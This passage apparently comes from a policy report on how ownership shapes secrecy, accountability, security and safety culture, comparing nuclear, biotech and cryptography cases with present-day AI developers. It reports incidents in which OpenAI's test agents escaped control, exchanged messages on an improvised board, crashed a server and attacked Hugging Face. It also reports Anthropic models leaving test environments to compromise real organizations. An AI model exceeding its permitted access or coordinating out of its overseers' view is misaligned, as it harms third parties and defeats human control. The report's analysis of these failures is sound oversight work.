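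Bonta's office can meet the company's senior managers every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a significant loss of its own rights or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. A San Francisco court would settle disputes. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so Bonta would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

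Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so in 2023 and failed, which supports his doubts. Almost every foundation director also sits on the company's board, so to exercise that control, most of them would have to overrule decisions they had helped make.

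### The safety committee since the deal

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers came from a lawsuit by Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he donated, and sought $150 billion. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict did not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit his agreement given the new evidence, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

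Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reported the testimony, noted that the public does not know when or why the delays happened. Some may have come before the 2025 agreement, since the committee already had the power to halt releases.

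In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and did not mention the committee. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the foundation can stop a release the company wants.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent it. Not For Private Gain traced the trouble to May, when agents in separate tests began exchanging messages on an improvised board. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed hacking tests three days later. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee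 its investigation, but by September the public did not know whether the committee had heard about any of these warnings before the attack.

The coalition also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had any dedicated staff. The agreement required OpenAI to add, within a year, a second director who serves only on the foundation's board, but by September, with about a month left, it had not named one. It had added two directors who sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The coalition opposed the restructuring and has reason to look for failures, but anyone can check who sits on the boards.

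### Suits over harm to ChatGPT's users

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Altman personally. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that the company and Altman marketed ChatGPT as safe while hiding serious risks, including to children (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability for a defective product and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, a court order to end the practices, the company's gains from them and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. State prosecutors have a separate criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

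Eight more states sued in their own courts on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely on consumer-protection laws and allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. They seek changes to the product, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has parental controls and other protections for young users and wants industry-wide policies. None of the nine state cases had reached trial by early December.

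These suits could change ChatGPT even if no judge rules on them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But that settlement came almost three years after the main group of state lawsuits. Much of the case against OpenAI may also concern versions of ChatGPT that predate the version for teenagers OpenAI introduced in August 2026.

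Dozens of private suits are also under way, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In one of the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They claim that ChatGPT was a defective product and OpenAI was negligent, and they want damages, age checks and parental controls. OpenAI denies responsibility, though it introduced parental controls a month after they sued.

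Whether a chatbot counts as a product matters in these cases, because people harmed by a defective product may not have to prove that its maker was careless. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product claims over her son's suicide proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company. The two sides settled in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### Harms too large for damages

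People harmed by an AI company do not face the immunity that defeated lawsuits by victims of Nevada's nuclear fallout. But they must still prove that the company caused their injuries, and any compensation usually comes only after the harm.

Damages also deter less as the possible harm grows. If a model caused 100,000 deaths and courts awarded $5 million for each, damages would total $500 billion. OpenAI might be worth more than that on paper, but its value depends on future sales and would probably collapse after such a disaster. Its shareholders could lose only what they had invested. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent a larger one.

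Price-Anderson's compulsory insurance and shared pool dealt with part of this problem for reactors, but the California and New York laws on frontier AI require neither. Insurers could still demand safeguards in return for coverage, but some want to avoid the risk altogether, which would leave them no say in how the developers they refuse to cover work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for AI risks, though another of its sources disputed the figure. It also reported that three large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies.

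Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages for a smaller accident if the same conduct had risked a disaster too large to insure. This rule would fit the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents reached only five customer datasets but showed that OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents for days. But a jury would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that did not happen, and American courts usually keep punitive damages in proportion to the actual harm.

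### What investors can demand

OpenAI's shareholders have little direct say over safety because the foundation chooses the directors. They have influenced the company mainly through conditions on new investment. In 2024, they used their strongest condition to press for a structure without limits on profit.

A public sale of shares would give outsiders more information. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was preparing for one in 2026 and that analysts expected it to value the company at up to $1 trillion. By September, reports put the sale in 2027 or sooner. An American company that goes public must describe its main risks and serious lawsuits in a filing, so OpenAI would have to disclose Florida's lawsuit. Investors can sue if the filing contains an important falsehood or leaves out an important fact.

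After listing, a company also has to report major security breaches. A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives companies four business days to report a cyber incident after they decide that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. That deadline is shorter than SB 53's 15 days. But a dangerous near-miss may not matter much to investors, especially at Google or Microsoft, where AI is one part of a huge business. A company can also satisfy much of the law with broad warnings about what might go wrong.

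Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contract and the foundation's power over directors would survive a stock market listing. Under the California agreement, the foundation could lose that power only with its own consent, and it would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice. New shareholders could still press the company to move faster, as earlier investors did.

### Employees who could not speak

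OpenAI also used shares to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They also could not mention that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

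Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel those shares. The company dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from reporting violations to regulators, which an SEC rule forbids. That rule protects reports of securities violations, so it would do little to help an employee worried about a dangerous but legal experiment. The clause mattered because few outsiders could have learned about such an experiment except from employees. OpenAI dropped the clause within days of the first report, faster than any court could have acted.

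### Lawsuits over unreleased models

Consumer-protection law works best when a company has sold something. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack had no customers, so the states had to find other arguments. In a letter on August 3, 2026, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop certain hacking tests until it could show it ran them safely. The letter did not have the force of a court order. Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

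Some of the October suits also asked judges to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models share human values. Such an order would stop work before it caused harm, whereas damages are awarded only afterward. But there is no accepted test of a model's values, so a judge would have difficulty deciding whether OpenAI had met the condition.

Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco on November 16. He relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. State officials had thought SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that OpenAI misled customers by promising secure, closely monitored tests, and that the tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected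 computer. The public nuisance claim does not depend on anyone having bought the model, because a public nuisance is an interference with rights the whole community shares.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to order the defendants to end the practices he is suing over, give up the profits from them, repay money wrongly obtained, and pay $2,500 each per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation, which would produce a much larger sum. In either case, the orders to end the practices would probably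 matter more than the money.

Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California judges applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to run similar tests, but that does not excuse OpenAI if its own tests were unsafe.

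Bonta also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. A judge can order a company to hand over more and penalize it for refusing, so the suit could reveal what the state's reporting law did not. OpenAI's written promises about its internal use of models have become harder to enforce. Not For Private Gain found that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 mostly covers models it releases to others, while its older, voluntary framework also covers internal use. The state can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework.

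Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked for much more on November 12, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They also rely on California's unfair competition law, and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The case is only weeks old and faces an early obstacle that Bonta's does not, because private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. If they get past it, they must convince a judge that developing these models is already an unfair business practice, although Congress and the state legislature have chosen not to ban it.

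## Secrecy, accountability, security and safety culture compared

Some differences between the cases, such as the federal government's immunity from many lawsuits, follow ownership closely, but others do not. Recombinant DNA research, which depended on public grants, was among the most open fields, while Celera, a private company, restricted its data by contract.

| Case | Secrecy | Accountability | Security | Safety culture |
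|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | Secret by law from creation | The president and a few members of Congress | Army protection, but Soviet spies got the design | Production came first; no outside board until 1988 |
| Civilian nuclear power | Open licensing, confidential peer reviews | NRC can close a plant | Guards and mock attacks under NRC rules | Peer inspection with a regulator behind it |
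| Recombinant DNA | Open meetings; companies kept trade secrets | Grant terms; companies volunteered | Aimed at escaping germs, not theft | Scientists paused, then relaxed rules as evidence grew |
| Bell Labs | Six months, then licenses and courses | Rate regulators and an antitrust court | Little left to steal after licensing | No grave hazard to test it |
| Celera | Access by contract | Customers and a public competitor | Contracts against copying | No grave hazard to test it |
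| Cryptography | NSA's near-monopoly gave way to publication | Voluntary review, export licenses, courts | Publication left little to steal | Authors could submit papers for review |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Talks private until early 2026 | Two courts, which disagreed | Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting | Company kept two limits on use |
| Government testing of AI | Unpublished framework, few public results | Companies' consent, then an export order | Early access for selected partners | Testers can advise but not require repairs |
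| OpenAI | Disclosed some test failures, not all | Two attorneys general and many lawsuits | Hacker read internal messages in 2023 | Hacking tests resumed after warnings |

### Classified information and trade secrets

Officials classify information to protect national security, while companies keep trade secrets to protect their business. Only officials with specific authority can classify ordinary government information, and they are supposed to be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Congress decided in advance that nuclear weapons data would be secret. A company decides for itself what to keep secret, and US law treats the information as a trade secret if the company takes reasonable steps to hide it and it is valuable because competitors do not know it.

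Government secrets and trade secrets also last for different periods. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information required an end date, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for the most sensitive material. Restricted Data has no end date. A trade secret lasts until somebody reveals it or works it out. A rival who independently discovers the same method may use it, whereas the government claims control over a bomb design even if a private citizen worked it out.

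Outsiders have more ways to challenge government classification than corporate secrecy. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an agency to release a document and sue if it refuses, though judges usually defer to the agency on national security. Activists' requests led to the release of the Hanford records that revealed the Green Run. The act does not apply to companies, so someone who lives near a data center cannot use it to ask OpenAI for its accident records.

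A judge normally examines a trade secret only when a company sues or prosecutors charge someone with theft. *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a lawyer for Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, argued at trial that the files Ding had copied did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. The jury disagreed. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over allegedly stolen trade secrets, and *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, collects the allegations. Such cases decide which company may use the information, not whether the public should have it.

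Employees have some protection in both systems. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to government officials or lawyers to report suspected violations of law. Government employees can take classified concerns to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Neither protection covers disclosures to journalists, and someone who gives classified information to a reporter risks prison.

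In practice, state secrets have lasted longer. The Green Run stayed hidden for 36 years, while OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the month it ended. But Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. The public learned how often OpenAI had lost control of agents only because California's attorney general demanded information, which he could not have done so easily with a classified federal program.

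### Public and private owners under the same law

Public and private organizations rarely do the same work under the same regulator, but American power plants, hospitals and water utilities come close. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well public and private owners obeyed two federal laws. The study used Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 for more than 4,200 water utilities, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

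Public owners did worse on every measure. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than similar private ones to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act, and 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and were 29% more likely to break water-monitoring rules. Regulators also penalized public violators less often. Among violators of the Clean Air Act, public facilities were 20% less likely to be fined, though only 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction. Public water utilities that broke the law were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement. These are relative differences, and the smallest would matter little in practice.

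Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, attribute the pattern to the different pressures on public and private owners. A private utility can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public one has to win political support for higher rates or taxes. A fine on a public agency takes money from the same people the regulator is trying to protect. A threat to close the agency is rarely credible if it is the only local supplier. An agency that objects to an order can also appeal to elected officials.

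The study is observational, so public facilities may differ from private ones in ways the records do not capture, such as the age of their pipes. Konisky also warned against treating the result as a simple argument for privatization, which can itself reduce accountability. Private owners have their own reasons to break the law. *Profiting from Pollution*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, examines federal civil enforcement against large industrial polluters and finds that violations were profitable overall even after penalties, and that the largest were almost always profitable.

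The nuclear weapons plants fit the pattern, since prosecutors in the Rocky Flats case charged the contractor but not the Department of Energy. Most of the public facilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied belonged to local governments and answered to a federal regulator. A federal AI program would be harder to discipline, because the program and its regulator would probably report to the same president.

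A company like OpenAI has no sovereign immunity. Nine states have sued it over harm to users, and California has sued over its tests. Immunity would have blocked or complicated many of those claims against a federal laboratory. Private developers are therefore easier to punish, though voters cannot remove the people who run them.

### Five levels of security

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

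- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of the world's most capable state hackers.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same states.

An attacker at the lowest security level, SL1, might spend up to $1,000 and a few days, while one at the highest, SL5, might have 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

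Companies rarely publish their security level. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but did not claim it would stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. A speaker in *Security*, a talk posted online by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, and said some still kept model weights on researchers' laptops. These statements may be out of date, and none comes from an outside inspection. If they are roughly right, the companies could not expect to keep out a determined intelligence agency.

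The market gives companies too little reason to go further. AI Frontiers argues that SL5 would be prohibitively expensive for any one company, and that isolating its networks would slow research and deter recruits used to Silicon Valley's openness. Companies also share much of the same free software, so each can wait for others to repair it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to close the gap. The White House has already promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

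### What insiders and hackers have taken

The Ding case is the best-documented theft from a leading AI company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

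In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s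 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). If Chhabria's description is right, Google's controls failed against an opponent far weaker than an intelligence service.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera, so the company installed one, and the FBI says it filmed an engineer checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on October 9 and charged him with trying to intercept conversations. There is no explanation in the criminal complaint of why he might have wanted the recordings, and OpenAI has seen no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data.

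That month the trade publication eSecurity Planet reported on an intrusion at Anthropic. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for outside researchers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by guessing its online location, helped by details from a hack of a recruitment company.

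Government staff have also exposed companies' models. In July 2025 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. After a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, the company told its staff but not the FBI. The breach became public only when the New York Times reported it more than a year later.

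No company is known to have lost the weights of a leading model in these incidents, while the Manhattan Project lost the design of its plutonium bomb. This does not show that companies are more secure, because a company may not know that a skilled state has stolen its weights, just as the project's security officers did not know in 1944 that Klaus Fuchs was a spy.

State and private employers both have to give some people access to what they most want to protect. Fuchs and Ding misused that access, and so did Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a private contractor. Gong copied more than 3,600 files, including files on missile-launch detection technology that the contractor was developing for the US government. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice.

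The state's advantage lies in how far it can screen and restrict people with access to secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels from model weights to research ideas, which are harder to guard because someone can pass them on in a brief conversation or capture them with a hidden microphone. It recommends dividing up information so that few people know a complete method. To protect against the strongest states, a developer might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication, some of which could require government help and years of preparation. General Groves imposed similar controls on the Manhattan Project, but Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

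Such a regime also harms safety in some ways. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found in their work on early nuclear policy that secrecy can severely damage an organization's ability to deliberate. An engineer who knows only one part of a model may not recognize a fault that involves several.

### Grades and near misses

Outsiders have tried to grade AI companies' safety practices, as INPO grades nuclear plants. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published an edition of its *AI Safety Index* covering eight companies. Its staff collected evidence from public documents and a voluntary questionnaire on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A panel of independent experts gave the letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five,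 including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D on its plans to control AI that matches or surpasses people.

The index mostly measures what companies disclose, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly, while one with careless staff could score well by publishing impressive documents. The experts judge how much each piece of evidence is worth. The institute that chose the indicators and the panel also campaigns as a critic of the companies, though that does not make the grades wrong. INPO's teams inspect nuclear plants directly and their grades can affect insurance premiums, whereas the institute can do little to a company that ignores its grades.

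Incidents are better evidence of safety culture because they show what staff noticed and what they did next. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had left a test environment and compromised real organizations, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Anthropic said the test machines had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests. None of the organizations had noticed, and Anthropic had not yet contacted one of them when it published its account.

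Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found. Before Three Mile Island, a warning from another plant reached operators too late, whereas this time one company's accident prompted a competitor to check its own work. But until then Anthropic had overlooked three break-ins, which it would have found without a rival's accident if it had watched its tests closely.

### An open letter from the staff

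On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Their appeal to the government suggests that many of them doubted a single company could slow down while its competitors kept going.

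The letter is useful evidence about whether staff can disagree in public. Two years earlier, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they criticized the company. But signing a letter is easier than reporting a fault in one's own team, and the number of signatories is hard to interpret because the companies employ far more people, many of whom have nothing to do with frontier models.

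In July 1945 the Manhattan Project physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first announcing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition went through official channels and never reached him, and the government kept it classified until 1961. The AI employees, by contrast, released their letter publicly. The war explains part of this difference, but secrecy law also gave the army a way to contain dissent that AI companies do not have.

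### Is ownership the cause?

The kind of hazard explains secrecy better than ownership does. Szilard urged physicists to keep fission results secret before the US government had a bomb project, though Hatz reports that a study by Grace found he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Congress later applied the Restricted Data rules to private citizens as well as government employees. In cryptography, the NSA tried to restrict university researchers because their work could affect intelligence gathering. But the government let Bell Labs announce the transistor, and publicly funded biologists debated recombinant DNA in open meetings. Commercial interest explains most of the exceptions, such as Celera's data and the details AI companies now withhold about their largest models.

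The effects of hazard cannot be fully separated from those of ownership, however, because states usually keep the most destructive weapons for themselves. Nuclear fission comes closest to a test of which matters, because the same physics underlies reactors and weapons. In 1954 the US government opened much of its reactor data to companies but kept weapons data secret, a distinction based on intended use. It also let companies own reactors because it wanted them used commercially.

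Whether there is an independent regulator explains more about safety than whether the operator is public or private. The Atomic Energy Commission inspected its own weapons plants, and privately owned uranium mines also lacked effective rules while they supplied the commission. Workers or neighbors suffered in both cases. Once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission existed, it could close both private and public reactors, including those of the Tennessee Valley Authority. AI companies are private, but as at the early weapons plants, most of the people who can stop a dangerous test work for the organization running it.

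Regulation does not fully explain differences in safety. Davis-Besse came close to disaster with both the NRC and INPO overseeing it, and biotechnology companies that no federal agency inspected caused no known outbreak, probably because the hazard was small. Ownership also has some effect, since Konisky and Teodoro found that private owners complied better than public owners under the same regulator.

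Ownership may matter most because it affects when regulation begins. Reactor owners needed a license from the start, but AI companies won hundreds of millions of users before any comparable licensing system existed. Privately developed technology can still be strictly licensed later. American drug companies sold new medicines without federal approval until 1938, when Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Congress acted after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

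## What governments can require of private developers, and what ownership would change

Congress can license an industry long after companies have started selling, as it did with drugs. For AI, it would have to decide which stage to regulate: obtaining chips or renting them from a cloud provider, training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it or selling it. The table shows what American officials can do at each stage, and through the company itself, under the law as of early December 2026.

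| Point of action | What officials can learn | What they can stop | What the law lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | Who has enough computing power for a frontier model, if sellers tell them | Exports of advanced chips | A license for buyers at home; a general duty on cloud providers to report large training runs |
| Training | What the developer publishes or volunteers | Almost nothing before a run starts | Advance notice or approval of a particular run |
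| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, in California and soon New York | Little, short of a lawsuit | Outside testing of a model that stays inside the company |
| Release | Results of voluntary tests | A particular model, through an export order | A published safety standard and a right of appeal |
| Purchase | Which terms a supplier will accept | The government's own use of a product | A hold on companies that decline the contract |
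| Harm | Records that a court or attorney general demands | Practices that a judge forbids | Compulsory insurance; a clear rule for near misses |
| The company | Filings for a charity review, merger or share sale | Some mergers and changes of control | A safety condition that covers every developer |

### Chips, cloud providers and training runs

Advanced chips are the easiest input to control because so few companies can make them. Belfield counts one to three firms worldwide at many steps of the supply chain. By comparison, each item on the export list shared by nuclear supplier countries has between six and 59 manufacturers. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Companies inside the United States can buy as many chips as they can find and afford.

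Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of the newest chips only if they accepted oversight of their training runs. Governments would keep a register of chips and check at random that owners still had them. Auditors could also send a puzzle to a chip in a data center at an unpredictable moment. A late answer would suggest the chip was busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

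This approach works only while better models need many more chips, as Belfield acknowledges. California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version, according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026). That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill's definition might still have missed the model. *Radical Optionality* proposes letting an agency update such definitions, which is quicker than passing a new law but gives unelected officials more power.

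Cloud providers can see things that officials cannot, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that they may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. According to the article, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted the government to the jailbreak that led to the June export order on Claude Fable 5. But Amazon has also invested $8 billion in Anthropic and develops its own AI models, so outsiders cannot easily judge its reasons for reporting or staying silent. Google owns both its data centers and its AI laboratory, so it has no outside provider to report on it.

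Control over chips could help governments control training. Belfield suggests that regulators first require notice of large runs and later approve each one in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Approval before training is the earliest point at which anyone could stop a dangerous model. But developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so officials would have to rely on forecasts. Testing the model during the run could help them correct some of their mistakes.

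When a company uses a model internally, its employees may be the only people who know how the model behaves. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Winter and Bullock point out that railroad workers already have similar protection for reporting hazards. The bill would cover far more people than California's SB 53, but it would still depend on somebody recognizing a danger and risking their career to report it. Winter and Bullock would add outside audits after reporting rules are in place.

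Officials can also act on the company as a legal entity. An antitrust settlement made AT&T license its patents, and charity law let two attorneys general set conditions for OpenAI. Since 1988, the Defense Production Act has let the president block foreign takeovers of American companies on national security grounds, and two administrations have also tried to use the act on AI developers directly.

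### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that military orders would not have to wait behind civilian ones. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other orders. President Trump used this power in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. The act also lets the government demand information about industries that matter to defense.

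President Biden used the information power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, how they protected their model weights, and the results of safety tests. The order also required reports on the largest computing clusters. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule requiring regular reports. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but no affected company objected to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to using a defense supply law for this purpose. The department abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order, so the reporting began and ended without a vote in Congress.

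In its February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to employ Claude without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts called such a use unprecedented. A Lawfare analysis argued that the act's reach depended entirely on what the government demanded.

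An order to deliver the existing Claude to the military before other customers would have been closest to the act's original purpose. An order to deliver it without Anthropic's two limits on use would have been harder to defend. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may normally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item, though the department can direct otherwise. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have gone furthest, because it would have made Anthropic create something it had never sold. The administration chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court has ruled on any of these demands.

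### Seizure, secrets, searches and speech

A government that owns an AI program does not need a special law to take it over, read its files, enter its buildings or decide what it publishes. If a private developer owns the program, the Constitution limits the government's power to do any of these things.

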